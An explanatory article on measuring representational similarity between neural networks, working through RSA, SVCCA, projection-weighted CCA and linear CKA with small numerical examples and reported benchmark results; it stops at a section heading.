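# CKA, SVCCA and RSA: what a single similarity score hides about where neural networks agree

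## Comparing how two networks represent the same inputs

A neural network processes an image or a sentence in layers of units. Each unit turns its input into one number, its activation, and passes it to the next layer. Together, a layer's activations make up the network's internal representation of the input at that depth. Two networks may give the same answers with different activations, so researchers in neuroscience and machine learning also compare their representations. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams, a computational neuroscientist at the Flatiron Institute, mentions a recent review that found well over thirty measures in use for such comparisons.

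Three well-known methods for comparing how two networks represent the same inputs are representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA). Each requires running both networks on the same set of inputs and reduces the comparison to a single number. That number describes the set as a whole and does not show which inputs the networks agree on.

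### The representation matrix

An input, also called a "stimulus" or "instance" in the literature, is one image, sentence or other item that both networks receive. Its representation at a layer is the list of activation values the layer produces for it. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe the geometric picture behind most of the field, in which a layer is a space with one axis per unit and each input is a point whose coordinates are its activations.

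Stacking the lists for all inputs gives the *representation matrix* X, with one row per input and one column per unit. Here are the matrices for two imaginary networks, each with two units, given the same three photographs.

| Input | Network A, unit 1 | Network A, unit 2 | Network B, unit 1 | Network B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| dog | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| truck | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

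Each row shows how a whole layer responds to one input, and each column shows how one unit responds across the whole set. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues prefer to read the matrix by column in *SVCCA* (2017). Real matrices are much larger. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) ran vision networks on 1,024 images from Wikipedia articles and took 1,280 or 1,536 activations per image, depending on the network.

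Before comparing the matrices, researchers usually *center* each one by subtracting each column's mean, so that the average representation over the set of inputs is zero. The column means are 4 and 3 in network A, and 3 and 4 in network B.

| Input, after centering | Network A, unit 1 | Network A, unit 2 | Network B, unit 1 | Network B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
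| truck | −3 | −2 | 2 | −3 |

Centering shifts every point by the same amount, so it preserves the distances between points but changes their dot products (the sums of the entry-by-entry products of pairs of rows). In network A, the dot product of cat and truck is 10 before centering, which makes them look alike only because every activation is positive. After centering, it is −8.

### Why unit-by-unit comparison fails

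In the toy data, network B is network A after a quarter turn. In both, the cat is close to the dog and far from the truck, by exactly the same distances. Comparing the networks' columns or rows directly misses this. Unit 1 is high for the cat and low for the truck in network A, and the reverse in network B. The cat's row is (2, 1) in network A and (−1, 2) in network B, and these vectors are at a right angle, so their cosine similarity is zero. The rows for the dog and the truck are also at right angles across the two networks. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) use a case of this kind in *Pointwise Representational Similarity* to argue that direct comparison misleads.

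One problem is that the order of units is arbitrary. Training starts from random weights, and nothing assigns a particular role to unit 1. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Layers also differ in width, as with the 1,280 and 1,536 activations above, so some units in the wider layer cannot be matched.

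Rotation is the less obvious obstacle. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate the activations that pass between the blocks of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, without changing its output. The matrix that turns words into activations is changed to produce rotated ones. The input weights of each block undo the rotation before the block's nonlinear step, the output weights apply it again, and the last matrix of the network removes it. The proof needs a normalization step that only divides each vector by its length, which rotation preserves. The common alternative, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average over units, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out one direction of the space. One has to fold the subtraction into the neighbouring weights before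 rotation leaves the output unchanged. With that done, a single language model has infinitely many rotated copies that behave identically, though the individual units of one copy bear little relation to those of another.

This matters because older evidence suggests that training does not produce the same neurons each time. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reports finding almost no single neurons, or small groups of them, that matched across networks. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same toy regression task from different random starting weights. The most active neurons in the two networks had quite different activations across the dataset. But when Raghu and colleagues looked for the best-matching combinations of neurons, the activations were nearly identical up to a change of sign. In this example, at least, the networks had learned much the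 same thing but spread it differently over their neurons.

### Similarity and dissimilarity matrices

One solution is to compare the inputs with each other inside each network, and then compare the two resulting tables. This avoids comparing activations in one network directly with activations in the other. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed this method in *Representational similarity analysis* for relating brains to computational models, where the problem of correspondence is at its worst because nobody knows which unit of a model should be matched with which voxel (a small cube of tissue) in a brain scan.

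A *similarity matrix* holds the similarity between every pair of inputs within one network. With dot products as the measure, it is the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ. For the centered network A, it looks like this.

| | cat | dog | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5 | 3 | −8 |
| dog | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| truck | −8 | −5 | 13 |

Network B gives the same nine numbers. The matrix has one row and one column for each input, whatever the width of the layer, and reordering the units does not change it.

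A *dissimilarity matrix* is the same kind of table with distances in place of similarities. Neuroscientists call it a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. It is symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal because each input is at distance zero from itself. In both toy networks, the Euclidean distance is 1 between cat and dog, about 5.8 between cat and truck, and 5 between dog and truck. Brain researchers often use one minus the correlation between two activation patterns as the distance instead. Kriegeskorte and Kievit read such a matrix as a list of the distinctions that a representation makes and those that it disregards. Both toy networks separate the truck from the two animals much more than they separate the animals from each other.

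### What a score should ignore

A similarity score is *invariant* to a transformation if applying it to either network's representation leaves the score unchanged. Choosing a score's invariances therefore means deciding which differences between networks to ignore, and there are three main candidates.

An *orthogonal transformation* is a rotation or reflection of the activation space. It changes X to XQ, where QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and leaves all distances and angles between inputs unchanged. The quarter turn that takes network A to network B is an example. Reordering units is also an orthogonal transformation. Swapping the two units of network A reflects its points across the diagonal, which is why Hosseini and colleagues allow reflections as well as rotations.

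*Isotropic scaling* multiplies every activation by the same positive number. If all of network A's activations doubled, every distance would double and every entry of the Gram matrix would quadruple, but the angles and the ratios between distances would not change. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* compares this to cities of different sizes. São Paulo covers far more land than Madison, Wisconsin, but that alone does not make their street layouts different.

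An *invertible linear transformation* replaces X by XM, where M is any matrix that another matrix can undo. It can rotate the space, scale it, or stretch it more in some directions than in others. For example, if we multiply unit 2 of network A by ten and leave unit 1 alone, the cat stays at distance 1 from the dog, but the truck's distance from the dog grows from 5 to about 30. This changes the geometry but loses no information, since dividing unit 2 by ten restores the original values.

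Researchers largely agree that a score should ignore the order of units, and most think it should also ignore rotation and overall scale. They disagree about invertible linear transformations. Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring them, because the next layer can apply the inverse matrix and keep the network's behaviour the same. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, did this on a small network for handwritten digits, multiplying the hidden representation by an invertible matrix and putting the inverse into the classifier on top. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of images changed by 0.13 on average, and the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after had an overlap of only 0.72, where 1 would mean identical sets. Cain concludes that one should either rely on quantities that stay the same under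 such a change or state which coordinates one has chosen.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued against this invariance. They proved that a score with it cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations when the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. In the toy example, the three centered points form a triangle around the origin, and an invertible linear transformation can turn any such triangle into any other, as long as neither is flat. A third network that placed the truck next to the cat and the dog far away would therefore count as identical to network A. Using more inputs than units would avoid this problem, but Kornblith and colleagues also objected that the relative scale of directions matters to training. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions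 in which the data vary most, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar directions of largest variance. If so, networks share the relative scale of directions, and a score that ignores it discards evidence of their similarity.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Cain's result establishes that a network could have a stretched geometry and behave the same, while Kornblith and colleagues were concerned with the geometry that training produces. Which of these matters depends on what one wants to know. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) adopts invariance to linear transformations because it studies what a model's outputs determine about its representations, and it does not claim that such measures are the right ones in general. It also notes that RSA's invariances depend on the similarity function the researcher picks.

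### What researchers use the comparison for

The most basic use of such a comparison is to test how much a network's representations depend on chance, by training the same architecture twice from different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights) and checking whether it learns similar representations both times. Kornblith and colleagues asked this question, and also asked whether layers of one architecture correspond to layers of another and how similar representations learned from different datasets are. Some researchers have since conjectured that networks in general converge on one shared representation.

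The two representations may also come from one network at different times. Raghu and colleagues compared layers during training with the same layers at the end to see which stop changing early. Others compare a model before and after further training. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), lists studies of model updates among the applications it covers, along with work on robustness and on distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one.

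The other major use is in studying brains. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes how neuroscientists compared the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, in monkeys and humans. The monkey data came from electrodes and the human data from brain scans, so the two datasets shared a set of pictures but no measurement channels. Comparisons between artificial networks and brains work the same way, and according to Williams they bear on whether the two follow similar computational principles despite being built so differently.

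### One score, three questions

Someone who reports that two layers have a similarity of 0.9 may want to know how alike the representations are over the set of inputs used, on which inputs they are alike, or, most ambitiously, whether the two networks compute the same thing.

A *set-level score* compares two whole representation matrices and returns one number. RSA, SVCCA and linear CKA in their usual form are all set-level scores. An *input-level score* returns a number for each row, measuring how similarly two or more networks represent that input. Saha, He and Khosla (2026) draw nearly the same distinction in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* and object that set-level scores hide how agreement is distributed over the inputs. A 2008 comparison of monkeys and humans, described in MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Object representations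 match closely between man and monkey*, already gave each picture its own value for how inconsistently the two species represented it. Most later work on neural networks nonetheless reported a single number. Kolling and colleagues argue for scoring inputs separately because a single number is of limited help to someone who has altered a model, say to make it less biased, and wanted to change some representations while leaving the rest alone.

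A similarity score cannot establish whether two networks compute the same thing. Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. They also point out that networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations, and that a high similarity score does not guarantee similar behaviour, because the score may ignore a difference that matters to the task.

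*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes a case in which even the similarity matrix can be misleading. When the inputs have a symmetry, as a set of pictures does if it contains each object at every angle, whole families of representations can serve the same function equally well and still have different similarity matrices. Any method that compares those matrices would give two functionally equivalent networks from such a family less than a perfect score.

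## Computing RSA, linear CKA and SVCCA

All three methods start from two representation matrices, X for one network and Y for the other, whose rows correspond to the same inputs in the same order. The example with the cat, the dog and the truck can't show how the methods differ. One network's representation is a rotation of the other's, so RSA on Euclidean distances, linear CKA and SVCCA all give a score of 1. The following example, with eight inputs and two units per network, is still small enough to work through by hand.

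| Input | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √3 | 0 | √3 | 0 |
| 2 | √3 | 0 | √3 | 0 |
| 3 | −√3 | 0 | −√3 | 0 |
| 4 | −√3 | 0 | −√3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Every column sums to zero, so centering changes nothing. Unit 1 is the same in both networks. It separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, and is zero for the rest. Unit 2 is zero for the first four inputs and splits the last four into pairs. Network X pairs 5 with 6 and 7 with 8, while network Y pairs 5 with 7 and 6 with 8, and the correlation between the two versions of unit 2 is exactly zero. The networks therefore share only one of their two distinctions. It isn't obvious what single number should describe this, and the methods below produce scores from 0.5 to 1.

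### RSA

The procedure in *Representational similarity analysis* is to compute a dissimilarity matrix for each network, turn each matrix into a list, and correlate the two lists.

The first step requires choosing a distance. With squared Euclidean distance, inputs 1 and 3 are (2√3)² = 12 apart in both networks, and each of the first four inputs is 3 + 1 = 4 away from each of the last four.

| Pairs of inputs | Number of pairs | Squared distance in X | Squared distance in Y |
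|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3–4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| any of 1–4 with any of 5–8 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 5–8, 6–7 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5–6, 7–8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5–7, 6–8 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The second step keeps only the entries above the diagonal, because a symmetric matrix repeats them below it. For n inputs this leaves n(n − 1)/2 values, which is 28 here and 523,776 for a set of 1,024 images. This step also drops the diagonal, because its zeros are the same for every network and would count as agreement. In the example, keeping them would raise the Pearson correlation from 0.897 to 0.927. *MVPA 8*, a set of course slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), instructs readers to always exclude the diagonal.

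The third step is to correlate the two lists. Both have a mean of 128/28, or about 4.57. The squared deviations from that mean add up to 310.9 in each list, and the products of the paired deviations add up to 278.9, so the Pearson correlation is 278.9/310.9 = 0.897.

Other equally reasonable choices give different scores. With the plain Euclidean distance instead of its square, 12 becomes 3.46, 4 becomes 2, and the Pearson correlation falls to 0.67. It was higher with squared distances because squaring exaggerates large distances, and the networks in this example agree about all the largest ones. The Spearman correlation, which replaces each distance by its rank before correlating, is 0.75 with either distance because squaring doesn't change the order. The main advantage of ranks is that they don't require assuming a linear relation between the two sets of distances, since a brain scanner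 or a difference in architecture may stretch large distances more than small ones. The NIMH slides give rank correlation as the default. Its drawback is that it treats a narrow gap between two distances the same as a wide one.

The choice of distance also determines what the score ignores. Correlation distance, which is common in brain research, is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones. It subtracts each pattern's average over the units and ignores the pattern's overall strength, so a pattern and a copy twice as strong have distance 0. This average is over a row of the representation matrix, whereas centering subtracts the average of each column.

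Correlation distance also depends on the axes, which is less welcome. Take two inputs in a three-unit layer, with activations (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1). The second pattern is the first with 1 subtracted from every entry, so their correlation is 1 and their distance is 0. Flipping the sign of the third unit throughout the network is a reflection, so it preserves all Euclidean distances. But the patterns become (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a correlation of −1 and a distance of 2. RSA with this distance can therefore give a network and its reflection a similarity score below 1. This is easier to accept for brain scans, because a voxel pools the activity of many neurons, which exaggerates the average relative to everything else, and subtracting the average partly undoes the distortion. The units of an artificial network don't need this correction. Brain recordings also contain measurement noise,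 which makes two patterns look further apart than they are, whereas a network run twice on the same image normally returns the same activations.

Another reason to use Euclidean distance is that, according to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the full distance matrix captures the information available in any linear projection of the representation, once the activations have been transformed to make the noise equal in all directions. Practice still varies, however. *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), uses Pearson correlation to compare activation patterns and Spearman correlation to compare the resulting matrices. Reporting "an RSA score of 0.8" is incomplete without saying how both the patterns and the matrices were compared.

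### Linear CKA

Linear CKA has fewer settings. Once X and Y are centered, Kornblith and colleagues compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The matrix YᵀX has one entry for each pairing of a unit in Y with a unit in X, and the entry is the dot product of their two columns. The numerator is thus large when units in one network vary together with units in the other, whichever units they are. The denominator makes the score 1 when a network is compared with itself, and keeps it between 0 and 1 otherwise.

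In the example, the two versions of unit 1 have a dot product of 4 × 3 = 12, and every other pairing gives zero. The numerator is 12² = 144. Both XᵀX and YᵀY have 12 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has norm √(144 + 16) = √160. Linear CKA is 144/160 = 0.90.

The formula compares units, but the same number comes out of comparing inputs. Write K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ for the two Gram matrices. The squared Frobenius norm of any matrix M is the trace of MᵀM (the sum of its diagonal entries), and moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change the trace. Hence

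‖YᵀX‖² = tr(XᵀYYᵀX) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(KL),

and because K and L are symmetric, tr(KL) is what one gets by multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. The same steps turn ‖XᵀX‖ into ‖K‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ into ‖L‖. So linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, each read as one long list of numbers.

The result can be checked using the Gram matrices for the eight inputs. Each network's matrix has sixteen entries of 3 or −3 among the first four inputs, sixteen entries of 1 or −1 among the last four, and zeros between the groups. The first block is the same in both networks, so it contributes 16 × 9 = 144 to the sum of products of corresponding entries. In the second block, the signs agree as often as they disagree, so the products sum to zero. The squared entries of each matrix add up to 160, so the ratio is again 144/160.

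Having two forms saves computation, because one can use whichever has the smaller matrices. A layer of 500 units run on 50,000 images requires 500-by-500 matrices in the first form and 50,000-by-50,000 matrices in the second. The invariances are also easy to see in the Gram form. Replacing X by XQ, with Q orthogonal, gives XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so rotation has no effect. Multiplying all activations by a constant has no effect either, because the constant cancels in the cosine. Stretching a single direction does change the score. For example, multiplying unit 2 of network X by ten lowers linear CKA from 0.90 to 0.03.

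Kornblith and colleagues derived the score from the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. Linear HSIC is ‖YᵀX‖²/(n − 1)², which grows with the scale of the activations, and CKA is the normalized version. They note that linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which dates from 1976. The option of replacing dot products with another *kernel*, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, is newer. They also tried the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two inputs grows. A bandwidth, which they set to a fraction of the median distance, controls how quickly it falls. The two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear one unless they stated otherwise.

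### Centered RSA is linear CKA

For several years, neuroscientists mostly used RSA and machine learning researchers mostly used CKA, and typical implementations of the two methods give different numbers. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, traces the difference to one step, centering the dissimilarity matrices. RSA with this step is exactly linear CKA when it uses squared Euclidean distances and compares the centered matrices by cosine.

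Centering here applies to both the rows and the columns of the dissimilarity matrix. From each entry one subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and then adds back the mean of the whole matrix. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centering removes both and leaves −2 times the centered Gram matrix. The factor −2 is the same for both networks, so it cancels in the cosine.

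We can check this on the eight inputs. In either network, the row of D for any of the first four inputs has mean 5, the row for any of the last four has mean 3, and the whole matrix has mean 4. The entry for inputs 1 and 3 becomes 12 − 5 − 5 + 4 = 6, which is −2 times their dot product of −3. The entry for inputs 1 and 5 becomes 4 − 5 − 3 + 4 = 0, and their dot product is also 0. Centering all entries of both matrices this way gives a cosine of 0.90, compared with 864/896, or 0.96, for the uncentered matrices. The Pearson correlation of 0.897 is close to linear CKA but not equal to it, because Pearson's formula subtracts one overall mean from the off-diagonal entries and does not remove the separate row and column means.

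The difference is too small to matter in this example, but it can be large. Williams gives a minimal case with three inputs in which linear CKA is 0 and the uncentered RSA score is about 1/3. A single active unit in each network is enough to produce these values, with activations for the three inputs of 1, −1 and 0 in X, and 1, 1 and −2 in Y. The dot product of the two columns is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances for the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are 4, 1 and 1 in X, and 0, 9 and 9 in Y. The uncentered RSA score is the cosine between these two sets of distances, 18/(√18 × √162) = 18/54 = 1/3.

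Williams adds that no arrangement of three points in the plane brings the uncentered score below 1/3. Squared distances are never negative, so a cosine of zero would require every pair of inputs to coincide in at least one of the two networks. If two of the three pairs coincide in a network, all three points do, and there is nothing left to compare. Each network can therefore have at most one coinciding pair. At least one pair then has a positive distance in both networks, so the score can't reach zero. An uncentered score of 0.4 on three inputs would look like modest agreement, even though it is barely above the minimum.

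For these three inputs, the Pearson correlation between the lists (4, 1, 1) and (0, 9, 9) is −1, because they move in exactly opposite directions. "No similarity" therefore scores 0 with linear CKA, 1/3 with the uncentered cosine and, in this case, −1 with Pearson RSA. This alone makes it risky to compare scores across papers that used different versions.

The equivalence extends to the RBF kernel, where the squared distances become 2 − 2k, with k the kernel value, and level off at 2 as the inputs get farther apart. Nonlinear CKA is therefore a centered version of neuroscientists' topological RSA, which flattens large distances to emphasize which inputs are neighbours. The equivalence does not cover RSA with Spearman correlation, which Williams sets aside as hard to analyse mathematically. He says more research is needed on whether RSA users should start centering. Researchers can now apply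 results about one method to the other, including bounds on how many inputs they need to estimate CKA accurately and the statistical tests that neuroscientists have developed for RSA.

### SVCCA

SVCCA compares the two layers directly, without a matrix of pairs. It is based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds combinations of units in one layer that vary together with combinations of units in the other.

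Raghu and colleagues begin with a singular value decomposition of each centered matrix. This finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The square of each direction's singular value is proportional to the variance along that direction. Raghu and colleagues keep the leading directions that together account for 99% of the variance and discard the rest, which they consider mostly noise.

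The second step applies CCA to what is left. CCA finds weights w for the columns of X and v for the columns of Y that maximize the correlation between Xw and Yv. This maximum is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then finds the next best pair, requiring the new combinations to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones in the same network, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. In practice, one computes all the correlations at once by replacing the columns of each matrix with an orthonormal basis, meaning columns of length 1 at right angles to each other that span the same space. If Q_X and Q_Y are the two bases, the canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y.

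The last step is to average:

SVCCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_c)/c,

where c is the number of directions in the smaller of the two truncated layers. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues list the mean of the squared correlations as the other standard choice.

In the eight-input example, the columns are at right angles, so the two directions are the two units. Their squared lengths are 12 and 4, or 75% and 25% of the variance. A threshold of 99% keeps both units. Unit 1 is perfectly correlated with a unit in the other network and unit 2 is correlated with none, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0 and SVCCA is 0.5. A threshold of 75% or less keeps only unit 1 in each network, which raises SVCCA to 1.0.

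Descriptions of the variance threshold also differ. The main text of the SVCCA paper refers to 99% of the variance, but the formula in its appendix adds up the singular values themselves, not their squares. In the example, the singular values are 3.46 and 2, so the first direction has a 63% share by that formula. At a threshold of 70%, the rule in the main text would keep one direction and give 1.0, while the rule in the appendix would keep two and give 0.5. *ReSi* describes a third rule, which removes every direction that explains less than 1% of the variance, though in their experiments Klabunde and colleagues kept enough directions to reach 99% in total. If a layer had 200 directions with 0.5% of the variance each, keeping 99% in total would retain 198 of them, while the 1% cutoff would remove them all.

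SVCCA truncates before applying CCA because CCA counts a direction with almost no variance as much as the one with the most. Raghu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 50-dimensional space A and two 200-dimensional spaces, B and C, that each contain all of A. The other 150 dimensions are noise in B and useful in C. CCA returns fifty perfect correlations whether A is compared with B or with C, so the correlations don't distinguish the two. If the noise has little variance, the singular value decomposition would keep about 50 directions of B and all 200 of C. The average correlation would still be 1 in both cases, so readers would see the difference only if the number of directions kept were also reported.

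Evidence suggests that a trained network can do without most of the directions in a layer. Raghu and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they restricted the activations of a 512-unit layer to the leading 25 SVCCA directions, without retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512.

### Weighting the correlations

A threshold either counts a direction fully or discards it. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the plain mean of the canonical correlations with a weighted mean, called projection-weighted CCA. They compared layers during training with their final states and found that many of the correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled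 best by the middle of training remained stable, while the 100 that had settled worst drifted, which suggested that the second group was noise. Including such directions in a plain mean makes networks look less alike than they are.

The weight of each canonical correlation is the amount of the layer's activity that its direction accounts for. If hᵢ is the i-th canonical combination, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column of unit j, then

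αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, and the score is Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ.

In synthetic data with a known mixture of shared signal and unshared noise, the plain mean fell as the proportion of noise dimensions grew. SVCCA did better, and the projection-weighted mean stayed nearly constant. For the eight inputs, the weights are √12 = 3.46 and 2, so the projection-weighted mean is 3.46/5.46 = 0.63.

The score is asymmetric because its weights come from only one of the two layers. Multiplying unit 2 of network X by ten leaves the canonical correlations at 1 and 0 but changes X's weights to 3.46 and 20. The score is then 0.15 with weights from X and still 0.63 with weights from Y.

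Kornblith and colleagues showed that these methods are closely related. Squaring the correlations and the dot products in the projection weights gives the R² of a linear regression, the share of the variance in X that can be predicted from Y. Linear CKA resembles CCA with each pair of directions weighted by the variance it explains in both networks. The example shows this relation, since every score there is a weighted average of 1 for the shared direction and 0 for the unshared one.

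| Score | Weight of the shared direction | Weight of the unshared direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVCCA, both directions kept | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 3.46 | 2 | 0.63 |
| Linear regression (R²) | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Linear CKA | 144 | 16 | 0.90 |
| SVCCA, first direction only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

These results are all correct, and they differ because the methods weight variance differently. The shared direction has three times the variance of the other, and linear CKA gives it nine times the weight. The score can therefore be 0.90 even when the networks group half of the inputs in completely different ways.

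### When the layer is as wide as the set of inputs

The choice of weighting is partly a matter of preference, but CCA without truncation also has a limitation that Kornblith and colleagues proved for every score that ignores invertible linear transformations. Their Theorem 1 applies to two n × p matrices X and Y, both of rank n, which requires p ≥ n. If multiplying the first argument of a score s by an invertible matrix never changes the score, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every representation Z.

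To prove this, we construct a matrix that turns X into Y. We first add p − n linearly independent rows to X, all orthogonal to the existing ones, to get a square, invertible matrix X′. We do the same for Y to get Y′. Now let A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is invertible because both factors are. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. By the assumed invariance, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

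Centering makes matters slightly worse. The rows of a centered matrix add up to zero, so its rank is at most n − 1, and the same argument already applies when the layer has n − 1 independent units. The cat, dog and truck example is such a case, with three inputs and two units. All canonical correlations in CCA then equal 1. If one filled two layers of seven units with random numbers for eight inputs and centered them, CCA would give a perfect score. Linear CKA would not reach 1 on such data, but it has a milder problem. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that it is biased when one samples only some of the inputs or units.

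Real networks do reach this width. A convolutional layer with 96 filters applied at each position of a 32-by-32 image has 98,304 units, more than the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set, so the arrangement of the activations matters a great deal. Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter's output over all positions, which would leave 96 columns. Raghu and colleagues treat each position in each image as a separate row when they compare a layer with the same layer at another time or in another copy of the network. This also leaves 96 columns, with 1,024 rows per image. When they compare different layers, whose positions do not correspond, they treat each position of each filter as a separate unit, which makes the matrices very large. They showed that a Fourier transform of each filter's output splits the computation into small blocks, and that the split is exact if the image set contains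 every shifted version of each image.

Truncation lets SVCCA avoid the theorem, because the number of directions kept is usually well below the number of inputs. But it also gives up the invariance that was the reason for using CCA. In the example with eight inputs, SVCCA is 1.0 at a threshold of 70%. Multiplying unit 2 of network X by ten raises that unit's share of X's variance to 97%, so SVCCA now keeps only unit 2 of X, while still keeping only unit 1 of Y. These two units are uncorrelated, so the score falls to 0. Kornblith and colleagues note in their comparison of the methods that SVCCA is invariant to linear transformations only if the retained subspace stays the same.

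### The layer-matching test

Theoretical objections alone might not have displaced SVCCA, but Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a test that a similarity score should pass. When two networks have the same architecture but were trained from different random starting weights, each layer of the first should score as most similar to the layer at the same position in the second.

Ten small convolutional networks, each with ten layers, were trained on CIFAR-10. The test was to match each layer of one network with the corresponding layer of another, for every pair of networks. Excluding the output layer leaves nine candidates, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

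| Score | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without normalization) | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The CCA family did about as well as guessing, or worse. Layer width probably contributed, because adding units to a layer can only raise its best correlations with another layer, so a wide layer looks similar to almost everything. No truncation threshold that Kornblith and colleagues tried for SVCCA revealed the order of the layers. HSIC, which has the same numerator as linear CKA but doesn't divide by each layer's own norm, matched fewer than a quarter of the layers. Without that division, a layer with large activations gets a high score with any partner.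 CKA with an RBF kernel matched 80.6% with a narrow bandwidth and about 99% with two wider ones.

This result made linear CKA the usual choice in machine learning. By 2025, Williams counted more than 1,600 citations of the paper and described the method as massively popular. But the test depends only on which of several scores is highest, so a method can pass it while all its values are too high or too low. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth correspond.

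The result doesn't carry over to every architecture. In the paper's appendix, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders, each with twelve sublayers, trained to translate English into German. All the scores did far better than chance. Projection-weighted CCA matched more sublayers than linear CKA at three of the four points within a sublayer where the researchers read out the activations. Directly after the attention or feed-forward step, for instance, it matched 96.1%, against 86.0% for linear CKA. The conditions suited CCA much better here, because all layers had the same width and each of the 75,804 words and word fragments in the test sentences counted as an input, far more than the number of units in a layer. But CCA ignores scale, so it missed a consistent difference in scale between the two kinds of sublayer that CKA detected.

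*ReSi* includes a related but more demanding test. Layers that are further apart in a network should be less similar, so Klabunde, Wald and their co-authors correlated each measure's scores with the distance between layers. They tested an image classifier (ResNet18), a language model (BERT) and a network that classifies the nodes of a graph (GraphSAGE). A value of 1 means that similarity always decreases as the distance grows.

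| Measure | ResNet18 | BERT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| SVCCA | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SVCCA does poorly on all three networks, so the 2019 criticism still holds for SVCCA, its main target. Projection-weighted CCA fails on the image network, as it did in the original test, but orders the layers of the other two networks perfectly. RSA, the oldest of the four methods, does at least as well as linear CKA on all three.

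## How one high score can cover disagreement on many inputs

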